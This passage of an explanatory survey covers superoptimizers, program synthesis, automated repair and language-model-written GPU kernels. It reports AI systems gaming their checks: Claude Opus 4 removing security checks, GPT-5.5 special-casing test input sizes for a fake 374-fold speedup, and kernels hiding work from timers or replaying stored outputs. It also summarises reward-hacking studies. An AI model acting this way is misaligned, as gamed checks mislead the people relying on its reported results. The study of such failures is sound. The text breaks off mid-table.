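Counting wrong bits also steered the search toward incorrect programs. One benchmark rounds a number up to the next power of two. The correct answer has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test. STOKE could not build a correct program for this benchmark from a random start, and it failed on two others that have similar near misses. The validator would have rejected the zero program, so the flaw in the score kept STOKE from finding a correct program but did not let a wrong one through. When STOKE started from the original code instead, it could still improve it for all three benchmarks.

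### Asking a solver for the constants

Many useful rewrites contain a number, such as the amount by which to shift a value. A single 64-bit constant has 2^64 possible values, too many to try in turn. Later superoptimizers leave the constants blank and give a solver a question of the form

∃c ∀x: R_c(x) refines T(x).

The solver must determine whether some choice of constants c makes the candidate correct on every input x. If T multiplies x by 8 and the candidate shifts x left by c places, the solver can return c = 3 with a proof.

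Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer*, built Souper, which optimizes code in the intermediate language of LLVM, a framework behind compilers for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. In Souper, the solver chooses both the constants and the arrangement of the instructions. It first looks for a program that gives the right results on a few inputs, then for an input on which that program fails. If it finds one, it rules out that program and repeats both steps, until it finds a program with no failing input. Souper looks first for a program with no new instructions, then for one with a single new instruction, and so on.

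Souper's proofs cover whether optimized code gives the correct results, but not whether it runs faster. When Sasnauskas and colleagues used Souper to compile the Clang compiler, the resulting binary was 4.4% smaller but ran about 2% slower, and they had not worked out why.

*Minotaur* (Liu, Mada and Regehr, 2023) applied the method to instructions that process many numbers at once. Minotaur lists possible instruction sequences and uses the solver only to find the constants. A separate tool, Alive2, checks whether each candidate refines the original. In the compression program gzip, Minotaur found compiled code that reversed the order of 32 characters, compared each with a full stop, and then reversed the order of the results. It removed both reversals, which cut the number of internal processor operations from 13 to three.

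### What "behaves the same" leaves out

STOKE compares only the live outputs, which are the registers and memory that later code will read. Massalin's four-instruction sign function is correct only if d0 is not one of them. If x is 5, the program leaves the right answer, 1, in d1, but it also replaces x in d0 with −10, so any later code that needed x would get the wrong value. The four instructions alone don't determine whether d0 is live.

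Some effects of a program do not appear in its final state. Code in an operating system may write to a device twice because the device acts on each write, and a program that writes once can leave memory the same. Regehr warned a reader with a home-made operating system that STOKE would break it, because STOKE did not preserve accesses to devices or to memory shared with other programs. He thought this would be easy to fix. The comparison also does not cover how long the code takes, even though timing that varies with a secret key can reveal the key.

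To keep the proof fast, STOKE's validator assumes that programs access the stack, their temporary working memory, only at fixed distances from the address in one register. The proof would not cover a program that accessed the stack any other way.

Floating-point arithmetic raises a different problem because it rounds results. In 64-bit arithmetic, let a = 10^16, b = −10^16 and c = 1. Then (a + b) + c gives 1, but a + (b + c) gives 0, because b + c rounds back to −10^16. A checker that requires identical results must therefore reject this reordering, even when it would be faster. Many callers don't need identical results, so a specification can allow some error, but it matters whether that error is measured against the inputs or the correct answer. Here the error of 1 is negligible compared with inputs of 10^16, but as large as the correct answer. An optimizer searching for faster code can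 use all the error the specification allows, in any direction that helps.

### The missing overflow test

Suppose a C programmer wants to know whether adding 1 to the integer x would exceed the largest value x can hold. On most processors, a number that goes past the maximum wraps around to the minimum, so the programmer writes the test `x + 1 > x` and treats "false" as a sign of overflow. With 32-bit integers, the test should be false only when x is 2,147,483,647.

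C's rules, however, make overflow of a signed integer undefined behaviour. LLVM represents this with two kinds of addition, which Sasnauskas and colleagues model separately. Plain `add` wraps round. `add nsw`, for "no signed wrap", has no defined result if the sum overflows. Suppose that a superoptimizer proposes replacing the whole test with the constant "true". The checker looks for a value of x that satisfies

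(x + 1 has a defined result) and (x + 1 > x is false).

With plain `add`, the first condition always holds and the solver returns x = 2,147,483,647 as a counterexample. With `add nsw`, the first condition excludes that value. The comparison is true for every other x, so there is no counterexample, and the checker accepts "true". The constant takes less computation than an addition and a comparison, so the search selects it, and the compiled program no longer tests for overflow.

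This is a correct refinement because the original allowed any behaviour at 2,147,483,647, and the new program has one of those behaviours. The programmer cared only about the case that the language leaves undefined, so a sounder proof or a better solver would not help. The programmer can fix this by writing the test as `x < INT_MAX`, where INT_MAX is C's name for the largest value. That comparison is defined for every x, so replacing it with "true" would fail the check.

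Processor specifications have such gaps too. Intel's manual leaves some result bits undefined, and chips set them differently. Even two types of core in one processor sometimes differ. In *sail-x86*, a formal model of the instruction set used in most PCs, Ueyama and Shinagawa (2026) found a case where Linux relies on behaviour that the manual leaves undefined. A rewrite that was correct only according to the manual could break Linux.

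### Optimizations that need a condition

The fastest program is sometimes correct only for the inputs that occur in practice. In one of Souper's examples, a program computes whether a equals x and differs from y. Souper finds no improvement. But if the code runs only after a branch has checked that x is less than y, a cannot equal both, and the second comparison is unnecessary. Souper takes such facts from the surrounding program and includes them in the proof. Without the branch, the shorter version would be wrong, because it would return true when a, x and y are all equal.

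Sharma, Schkufza, Churchill and Aiken made this the subject of a 2015 paper, *Conditionally Correct Superoptimization*. Their term covers code that equals the original only under stated conditions on its inputs. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, give a general form. Let f be the original, g the specialized version and P a condition that a program can test. The proof obligation is

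∀x: P(x) → f(x) = g(x).

The safe way to use g is inside a third program that runs g if P(x) holds and f otherwise. That program matches f on every input but has to test P(x) at each call. If every caller already guarantees P, an engineer can leave out the test and use g alone. But the proof doesn't cover a new caller that violates P, so someone has to keep track of the condition for as long as g is in use.

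### Why the search also tests its checker

Nearly all the candidates in a superoptimizer's search are wrong, and many of the wrong ones need very little computation. A program that just returns zero, for example, needs less than almost any program that does real work. Minotaur checks candidates in order of estimated computation, starting with the least. If the checker wrongly accepts a candidate that needs little computation, the search is likely to choose it over every correct program. A checker with a random one-in-a-million chance of accepting each bad candidate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one in a million. Real errors are less random, because a mistake in the checker's account of one instruction would affect every candidate that uses the instruction in the same way.

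Liu and colleagues had many chances to make such mistakes, because they had to define 165 processor-specific operations in Alive2. They tested the definitions by running each operation on random inputs and comparing the results with Alive2's. This quickly exposed 14 bugs, 11 of which gave wrong results. In one case, the definition of an instruction that averages two numbers failed when their sum overflowed, much as the midpoint calculation did in Bloch's binary search. After they fixed the 14 bugs, extensive testing found no more. They still say bugs might remain in their definitions, Alive2, its solver and their own code for extracting and replacing program fragments, all of which belong to the trusted base.

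The evidence on Alive2 itself is fairly reassuring. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii looked for cases where it approves an incorrect optimization. These are hard to find by watching the LLVM compiler, because nearly all of its optimizations are correct. Their first method used a random program generator to produce a function free of undefined behaviour, made a small change that didn't introduce any, and ran both versions. If the results differed, Alive2's approval of the pair would be a bug.

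The second method was Minotaur, which the researchers realized had been doing a similar job by accident. Each search gives Alive2 a huge number of wrong candidates. Any wrong candidate that Alive2 approved could end up in a compiled program, and the researchers routinely compile large open-source programs with Minotaur and run those programs' test suites.

Regehr and Livinskii summarized what both methods had found as "Not much!" This counts against assuming that any checker will fail under a hard enough search. But Minotaur's search is limited, because it builds short, loop-free fragments from a fixed list of operations and does not learn where Alive2 is weak. A wrong approval would also go unnoticed if no test suite ran the affected code. Regehr and Livinskii were not certain that Alive2 was free of such bugs, and suspected that any would be in features that neither method exercises much,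 such as function attributes. A solver that could study Alive2 and choose its own constructions might try those features first.

### Machine learning takes over the search

AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, used reinforcement learning to find faster machine code for sorting very short lists. Ye and colleagues place it among the systems that check correctness by running programs rather than by proof. A few runs are as good as a proof for sorting programs that only compare and move their inputs, because their behaviour depends only on the inputs' relative order. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, so 13 tests cover every case, but few other programs are so easy to test completely.

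In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tried language models on longer programs, with loops and about 130 lines of assembly code each. Existing equivalence checkers could not handle these programs, so the researchers used tests instead, about nine per program. They gave 23 models the output of gcc at full optimization and asked for something faster. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4, produced code that passed every test for 51.5% of the 200 evaluation programs, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. The researchers then trained a small model with reinforcement learning. Its reward was the speedup if all tests passed and zero otherwise. Its pass rate rose from 61.4% to 95.0%, and its code ran 1.46 times as fast as gcc's on average. The tests did not exercise 12.7% of the branches in the programs.

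Some of Claude Opus 4's speed came from removing security checks. Compilers often place a secret value on the stack and check it before a function returns, because an attacker who overruns an array would probably overwrite it. Claude Opus 4 removed these checks in about a quarter of the programs that passed all their tests. In one example it also replaced a checked printing function with an unchecked one. On ordinary inputs the output is the same and the code is slightly faster, so passing the tests did not require the protection. A proof based on the C source would not have required it either, because the check does not appear in the source and overrunning an array is undefined behaviour.

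Proving equivalence is now practical for some of this work. Ueyama and Shinagawa took 5,446 short, loop-free blocks of handwritten assembly code from seven widely used programs and asked a language model for shorter versions. It proposed 789. Their checker proved 714 of these equivalent to the originals, found counterexamples for 41, and could not decide 29. The other five were not valid code. The share refuted, about 5%, is not comparable with the failure rates in *SuperCoder*, because the blocks were much simpler and the model did not have to propose a version for every block.

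Weaker checks let more errors through. Ye and colleagues cite a system that combined a checker of limited depth with a language model as judge and had a false acceptance rate of 33.8%. They also describe a system that appeared to achieve a sixfold speedup by regenerating the test values instead of storing them.

In Ye and colleagues' own experiments, an AI agent had to write a faster version of a function and prove that it equals the original on every input. Both the function and the proof were in Lean, a language for programs and proofs whose small core program checks each proof. The agents succeeded for 156 of 189 functions, with a median speedup of 12% and much larger gains where they found a better algorithm. Ye and colleagues could safely show an agent the inputs they would use to measure speed, because code tuned to those inputs could be slow on others but would still have to give the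 same outputs as the original.

They also tried 17 real applications, which first had to be translated into Lean from C, C++, Go or Rust. The agents produced 92 faster functions with proofs, and 47 of 51 usage scenarios ran faster, with an average speedup of 12% across all 51. The proofs compare each new function with the Lean translation, but only tests check the translation against the original application.

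## Program synthesis and automated repair

A superoptimizer starts from a working program, which determines the correct output for nearly every input. *Program synthesis* searches for a program that meets a specification, without a working one to start from. The specification may be a few examples, a set of tests or a *contract*. A contract consists of a precondition, which must hold when a function starts, and a postcondition, which must then hold when it finishes.

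### Learning from counterexamples

The usual method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Souper uses one version of it, alternating between proposing a program and looking for an input that makes it fail. According to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), the method began with program sketching, in which a programmer writes a partial program and the search fills in the blanks.

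Suppose a museum charges the child price up to age 12 and the adult price from age 18, and nobody has thought about the ages between. The sketch is "charge the adult price if age ≥ c, otherwise the child price", where c is a whole number from 0 to 100. That gives 101 candidates. The specification, for every age from 0 to 100, is

(age ≤ 12 → child price) and (age ≥ 18 → adult price).

A synthesizer proposes any c that gives permitted prices for the ages collected so far. A verifier then asks a solver whether any age violates the specification. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes this step as checking whether the specification's negation can be satisfied. If the solver finds a violating age, that age is added to the collection and the loop repeats.

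| Proposed c | Counterexample | Consequence | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a 5-year-old pays the adult price | c ≥ 6 | 95 |
| 50 | a 30-year-old pays the child price | c ≤ 30 | 25 |
| 10 | a 12-year-old pays the adult price | c ≥ 13 | 18 |
| 20 | an 18-year-old pays the child price | c ≤ 18 | 6 |
| 15 | none | accept | 6 |

*Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) points out that each new candidate satisfies the specification on all the earlier counterexamples, so the loop never proposes the same wrong program twice. The loop must therefore end if there are finitely many candidates, but it may run forever if there are infinitely many. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) proves that, in the infinite case, always choosing the smallest counterexample would not let the method solve any more problems.

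The collection contains only four ages, but the verifier's last check covers all 101. Some versions of the method use a weaker verifier that can find counterexamples but can't prove that none exist, so a program it accepts may still violate the specification.

Six values of c satisfy the specification, and they differ only in what visitors aged 13 to 17 pay. The search returned 15 because of the order in which the solver happened to try numbers. If it had also maximized ticket revenue, it would have returned 13. A sketch that set the price for each age separately would allow 2^5 = 32 price lists, including one on which 14-year-olds pay more than 15-year-olds. Further rounds of the loop would not remove any of these lists, because they all satisfy the specification.

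### Repairs that pass the tests

GenProg, the repair tool from the sorting example, patches programs by deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the same program. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large C programs.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. They applied each patch, ran the program on the test inputs and compared its outputs with the correct ones. They then checked whether the passing patches had removed the defect. The last column below gives the number of passing patches that amount to deleting one piece of code or making the program exit that code early.

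| Tool | Patches checked | Passed the tests | Correct | Passed by a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the patches failed their own tests, but the tools accepted them because of faults in the test software. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not what image it produced. The test script for the PHP language was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's test software ran it on the patched copy of PHP, so a patch could change the behaviour of the script meant to test it.

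GenProg's five correct patches repaired two of the 105 defects. Most of the wrong patches that passed the tests removed the feature that contained the bug. Such a patch passes when one test triggers the bug and no other test uses the feature. Some patches removed an overflow check from libtiff, which restored an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. Others left programs unable to do ordinary tasks such as decompressing files.

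Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, and correct patches for three of them. GenProg found passing patches for 18 defects and correct patches for two, so its evolutionary search had added little to what deletion could achieve.

Stronger tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the test software, added a test to catch each wrong patch and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg could not construct the right repairs, in which case a tighter specification could only rule out wrong ones. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could do so for only three of those.

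### Measuring overfitting

A patch *overfits* if it passes the tests that guided the search but fails others that check the same intended behaviour. Also in 2015, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, measured overfitting on 998 faulty programs that students in an introductory course wrote for six small assignments. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's text, and a tool generated most of the other from a model solution.

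Given all or a sample of the instructor's tests, GenProg found a patch for 466 of the 778 versions that failed at least one test. The median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests, which GenProg had not been given. Fuller test suites led to better patches. But when a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg's patch was more likely to break generated tests than to fix them. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the extent did not differ significantly from GenProg's. The model solutions are all under 25 lines long, so the percentages may not carry over to large software.

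One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program failed when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. GenProg, guided this time by the six generated tests, changed the program to return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests, (2, 0, 1), had a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number. The patched program therefore passed all six tests, but it returned 8 for (6, 2, 8), whose median is 6.

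With a different random seed, GenProg produced a patch that returns the third number only when the earlier checks have ruled out the other two. This patch is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues fault it for returning a number as soon as it equals another, but if two of three numbers are equal, that value is the median. Both this patch and the incorrect one passed the six tests, so the seed determined which the student would have received.

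Lehman and colleagues collected several anecdotes about GenProg besides the one about sorting. In one project, the scoring included a limit on processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none. In another anecdote, one candidate deleted the file of correct answers, and both it and the other candidates received perfect scores.

Weimer describes a web server with five tests and a security bug in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. GenProg removed the server's POST handling altogether. Given a sixth test, it produced a good repair. Weimer suggests checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass any given test.

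Some bad patches can be caught without knowing the right output. Yang (2017) describes Opad, a tool that generates extra inputs and rejects a patch if the patched program crashes or misuses memory on them. Opad filtered out 321 of 427 overfitted patches from GenProg, AE, Kali and another tool. It would miss a patch that returns wrong answers without crashing or misusing memory.

GenProg's developers have since argued that deletion is sometimes acceptable. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a repair to OpenLDAP, a directory server, that removed a faulty loop and so limited request tags to 127. OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so users would notice no difference. They consider it too strict to require a patch to match the human developer's fix. This is fair for OpenLDAP, but it does little to weaken the results of Qi and colleagues,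 who had a failing test for every GenProg patch they called incorrect.

### Repair by language models

Language models can write far larger repairs than GenProg, whose patches usually changed one or two lines. They can also read the bug report and the surrounding code, so they don't rely only on tests to work out what the user wants. But according to Le Goues and colleagues, tests are still the usual way to decide whether to accept a repair, and they leave the same kinds of behavior unchecked. In the *SuperCoder* experiments of 2025, where the goal was speed rather than repair, Claude Opus 4 removed security checks, which resembles what GenProg's patches did to libtiff. Ye and colleagues found that by 2026, AI agents could often supply a proof along with their code.

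Le Goues and colleagues report, from informal conversations, that developers who once had no patience for unreliable tools are now willing to correct slightly wrong suggestions from a language model. They cite a 2024 study in which seeing a correct patch raised people's odds of fixing a bug much more than seeing an overfitted patch lowered them.

### Frame conditions

The patches that deleted features passed the tests because those tests covered the behaviour that had to change but very little of the behaviour that had to stay the same. Contracts can cover both. A *frame condition* specifies what a function may change and requires everything else to stay the same.

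Suppose a bank keeps 1,000 balances in an array B, and a function transfers an amount m from account i to a different account j. Writing B′ for the balances afterwards, a first attempt at a postcondition is

B′[i] = B[i] − m and B′[j] = B[j] + m.

A function that makes the transfer and empties the other 998 accounts satisfies this. The missing frame condition is

∀k ∉ {i, j}: B′[k] = B[k].

Verification languages help in part. In Dafny, a `modifies` clause lists the objects that a method may change. But if the balances are in one array, listing that array permits changes to all 1,000 of them, so the programmer still has to write the condition on k. A frame condition covers only what the model of the program contains. If the model has balances but no transaction log, a function that erases the log can still pass verification.

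For a repair, the natural frame condition is that the new program f′ agrees with the old program f wherever the bug does not arise:

∀x ∉ Bug: f′(x) = f(x).

Here Bug is the set of inputs that the old program handles wrongly. This set is usually unknown in advance, and finding it is much of the work of repair. The previously passing tests check this condition on a few inputs outside the set.

### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

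Some programs, such as the controller of a lift or a robot, respond to their surroundings indefinitely, so their specifications have to describe endless sequences of events. *Reactive synthesis* constructs such a controller from assumptions A about the environment and guarantees G that the controller must meet. The standard requirement is A → G, which is also true whenever A is false.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example in which, at each step, the environment may send a request and the controller may send a grant. The specification assumes that the environment sends infinitely many requests and never repeats a request before receiving a grant. It requires the controller to grant each request at the next step.

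A controller can meet this specification by granting every request or by never granting any. If it never grants any, a second request from the environment breaks the assumption about repeats, while sending only one request or none breaks the assumption about infinitely many requests. A is therefore false in every possible run, so the controller satisfies A → G without granting a single request. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises a win provided that no player gets hurt, and then injures one of them.

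Many synthesis tools accept only a restricted class of specifications called GR(1), for which synthesis is much faster. They also apply a stricter rule, under which the controller may not break a step-by-step guarantee until the environment has broken a step-by-step assumption. This excludes the controller that never grants, because it breaks the guarantee at the step after the first request. But if the guarantee requires only that a grant come *eventually*, the controller doesn't break it at any particular step, so never granting satisfies the specification again.

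Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found the same behaviour in a maze where two robots must repeatedly pass through a narrow passage to reach their own goals. The specification for one robot assumes that the other keeps reaching its goals. A standard tool, slugs, produced a controller that permanently parks its robot in the passage or on one of the other robot's goals. The other robot can no longer reach its goals, so the assumption fails and the parked robot doesn't have to reach its own.

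Their remedy is an extra condition on the controller. Let L be the set of infinite runs that can occur under the controller, and let pfx(L) be the set of all finite beginnings of those runs. Treating A as the set of runs in which the assumptions hold, they require

pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ A).

At every point, the environment must have some way to continue that satisfies the assumptions. Parking in the passage and never granting a request both violate this condition.

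In measurements on mazes of different sizes, the new method took longer and produced larger controllers than the standard method. In every case below, the standard method's controller blocked the other robot.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard method | With the extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
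| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Much of the difference in controller size arises because parking is easier than sharing a passage. When Majumdar and colleagues let the other robot jump over obstacles, so that nothing could block it, the standard controller for the 3 × 20 maze needed 3,926 states and the new one needed 6,000. Both methods have the same asymptotic worst-case complexity.

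The extra condition guarantees only that some way forward exists. The other robot might need to go back and recharge first. If the specification omits this, the controller may leave open only a route that the other robot can't take.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranks controllers by how well they cooperate with their environment. Ideally, a controller makes both the assumptions and the guarantees hold. If that is impossible, it should meet its guarantees whenever the assumptions hold and always leave the environment able to satisfy the assumptions. If that is also impossible, it should allow at least one course of events in which both hold. The method picks the highest achievable level of cooperation and moves to a higher one if the environment later allows it. It handles a much broader class of specifications than GR(1). Its worst-case running time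 is doubly exponential in the length of the specification, as it is for ordinary synthesis for the same class.

An assumption can also fail without the controller causing the failure. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a forklift whose specification assumed that turning would always clear the view of its distance sensor. The synthesized controller looked right on inspection, but when it ran, the forklift drove into a corner, turned to face another wall and stopped. After its designers weakened the assumption so that turning only had to clear the view *eventually*, the forklift turned once and waited for the obstacle to go away.

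### Contracts written by language models

An ordinary contract also has the form A → G: if the precondition holds, the postcondition must hold afterwards. If no input can satisfy the precondition, the contract is *vacuous*, and a verifier will accept any program. More often a contract is too weak, like GPT-4's condition for the common elements of two lists. The risk is greater when one model writes both the contract and the code, because the same misunderstanding can appear in both and the proof will still succeed.

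*Mutation testing* can expose such contracts, as it did GPT-4's, by counting how many deliberately wrong results they reject. For the median of (2, 6, 8), the right answer is 6, and the wrong answers might be 0, 2, 7 and 8. Three possible contracts for a result r do very differently:

| Contract for the median of a, b and c | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|
| r equals a, b or c | 2 of 4 |
| at least two inputs are ≤ r, and at least two are ≥ r | 4 of 4 |
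| the same, with the precondition a < b and b < a | 0 of 4 |

All three contracts accept the correct median, so checking them only against correct results would not distinguish them. The top one also accepts 2 and 8. A verifier could prove that GenProg's faulty median program satisfies it, because that program always returns one of its three inputs. The middle contract accepts only the median. The bottom one has a precondition that can never be met, so it rejects nothing.

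A solver can detect an impossible precondition by searching for an input that satisfies it. That search would not flag a precondition such as a = b = c, which some inputs satisfy. The contract would then be correct for those inputs but useless for most others, and it would again reject none of the four wrong answers.

Engineers can also mutate the program instead of its output and check whether the proof still succeeds. The results are harder to interpret because some mutations are harmless, about 30% of them for source code according to Le Goues and colleagues. If a mutant passes, the contract may be too weak, or the mutant may be another acceptable program. For example, if someone changes the museum's program so that 15-year-olds pay the child price, the program still satisfies the contract, and only the museum can decide whether the change is a mistake.

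## GPU kernels written by language models

A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs thousands of small calculations at once. A *GPU kernel* is a program that runs on a GPU, for example to multiply two matrices. AI models spend most of their computing time in kernels, so faster kernels save money. Most developers use the kernels that come with PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, and researchers now ask language models to write faster replacements.

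PyTorch's version of the code serves as the specification for a kernel, as the original program does for a superoptimizer, and a timer measures the kernel's speed. The checker only runs tests, and it often shares a process with the code it is testing. The best-known set of tasks is KernelBench, from Stanford University, with 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete model architectures. *KernelBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the tasks, reports that fewer than 15% of the kernels that language models wrote at the time were faster than PyTorch's.

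### One evaluation run

A *harness* is the program that runs and scores a kernel. The steps below follow *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), and each depends on an assumption.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Compile the kernel and load it | The new code leaves the harness's own functions alone |
| Generate inputs of a fixed size, with random values from 0 to 1 | A kernel that works on these inputs works on others |
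| Run PyTorch's version and the new kernel, and compare the outputs | The kernel computed its output, and small errors don't matter |
| Run the kernel three times to warm up, then time ten runs | The timed runs do all the work, and it finishes before the timer stops |
| Divide PyTorch's time by the kernel's time | PyTorch ran the way its users would run it |

The comparison allows for rounding error. If k is a number in the kernel's output and r is the same number in PyTorch's, the kernel passes when

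|k − r| ≤ τ + τ|r|

for every number in the output. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.001 for 32-bit numbers, so if the right answer is 2, anything from 1.997 to 2.003 passes.

### Scoring without doing the work

*KernelBench v0.1*, from the Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists the failures the lab has seen most often. Some kernels do nothing but still pass the comparison, because the harness reads their output from memory where PyTorch's version has just left the right answer.

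Other kernels do their work where the timer doesn't measure it. A GPU can take work from several queues, called streams, and the harness timed only the main one. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning whose kernels opened extra streams, which were still running when the timer stopped. The system's kernels also stored results under the input's memory address, so a later run at the same address only looked up the answer. GitHub users also found code that returned an object that delayed the calculation until something read the object.

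Some submissions contain no new kernel and call PyTorch or Nvidia's matrix library instead. Others include a new kernel but never run it. The outputs are correct and the measured time may be accurate, so comparing outputs cannot detect the substitution. It is a fault only if the task was to write new code. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) measured both correctness and use of the required language on tasks that specified one. The model Kimi K2.6 got 23 operations right, but its code spent most of the GPU time in the required language for only 10. Claude Opus 4.7 got 24 right and wrote mostly in the required language for 26, so at least two of its genuine kernels failed the tests.

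The remaining kind of failure is code that is valid only for the test's inputs, and Zhang and colleagues document an extreme case.

### A speedup of 374 times

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. GPT-5.5's submission for the ReLU task checked whether the input had 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size the test uses. If so, it returned the input unchanged. The test inputs are never negative, so the output was exactly right and would have passed even with a tolerance of zero. The harness reported a 374-fold speedup.

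No real ReLU kernel could be 374 times faster than PyTorch on this task. The input holds 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, so reading them and writing the results moves 12.9 gigabytes. The H200 GPU in the experiment can move at most 4.8 terabytes per second, so the job takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. PyTorch would have to take a full second for a real kernel to be 374 times faster. Scaling Intelligence Lab measured about 7 milliseconds for its ReLU task on the H100, which has less memory bandwidth.

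The calculation reveals an error but not its cause, which Zhang and colleagues found by multiplying the test inputs by −1. The kernel then returned negative numbers where ReLU gives zero. Changing the input size would have hidden the problem, because the submission ran a proper ReLU kernel for every other size. Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate, and the size check is hard to explain as an honest mistake. But as with the models that exploited the chess environment, this behavior is not evidence of a separate aim.

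An implausible speedup can also come from a badly chosen task. One KernelBench task replaces every positive number with zero and later does the same to every negative number, so the answer is always zero. A kernel that returns zeros immediately is correct, and a superoptimizer could prove it. Zhang and colleagues excluded three tasks with constant answers, on which such kernels could show speedups of 30 to 200 times. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had earlier removed 43 tasks for constant outputs and other defects.

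### Sakana's claims and the choice of baseline

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had to retract some of the speedups it claimed in 2025 for its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which summarizes the company's follow-up work, some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, from tricks such as storing the outputs for particular inputs or assuming particular model weights. The reported speedup across 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times once Sakana's researchers excluded the contaminated tasks.

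In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) later examined 229 kernels from Sakana's published archive. They judged that 120 failed and 94 passed, and could not decide on the other 15. They found library calls in 93 kernels and wrong outputs in 35. The failure count makes the kernels look worse than they are, because they required each kernel to do its main calculation itself, and Sakana's prompts had not banned library calls outright.

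Legitimate kernels can also look faster than they are if the baseline is slow. Nvidia's recent GPUs have a mode called TF32, which multiplies matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. PyTorch users can turn it on with one setting, but KernelBench left it off. Zhang and colleagues turned it on and also tested each kernel on negated and rescaled inputs. The kernels written by GPT-5.5, the best of their seven models, fell from an average of 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times.

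Most of the drop in speedup came from letting the baseline use TF32. On chains of operations, that change alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the extra inputs lowered it only to 0.85. The extra inputs mattered more for single operations, where they cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 before any change to the baseline. GPT-5.5 could still beat a fair baseline: it reached 1.63 on chains of operations in a 16-bit format for which PyTorch already uses the fast hardware. These results are from May 2026, and the models could not revise their code after seeing how it ran.

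### How often models cheat

Published rates differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, covers thousands of runs by three frontier models in five agent configurations. The agents could see their scores on one set of tasks, and the researchers also scored the code on a second, held-out set. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimizations improved the visible score without improving the held-out one, compared with 46.8% on a set of algorithm-design problems. The overall rate rose with longer searches, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The researchers call all of this reward hacking, though the count would include honest tuning that failed to generalize.

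*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports a narrower count. Runtime checks and a language model that inspected the code flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common violation, in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate at lower precision than the task specified and convert the result back. Another 3.3% overwrote functions such as the timer, 2.5% hid work on extra streams and 1.6% replayed stored outputs. Lower precision is a borderline case because practitioners routinely use TF32, which also gives up precision for speed.

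Li and colleagues audited 716 kernels, including Sakana's, and compared the results with the verdicts of six existing validators. Among the kernels in the two main collections that a validator had accepted and the audit could decide, 56% to 71% failed the audit. Only 4% to 10% showed evidence of wrong outputs, and most of the others failed for calling a library. Human reviewers who allowed openly declared library calls estimated failure rates of 44% to 52% for the same kernels.

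Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, measured how easy tests are to cheat. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the tests for 1,968 computing tasks without solving the tasks, and did not show the models the test code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Because the models were told to cheat, this figure does not show how often they would cheat unprompted.

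For current models on ordinary agent tasks, the best comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It also counts agents that overstep their task, for example by deleting another team's files. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives the figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

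| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
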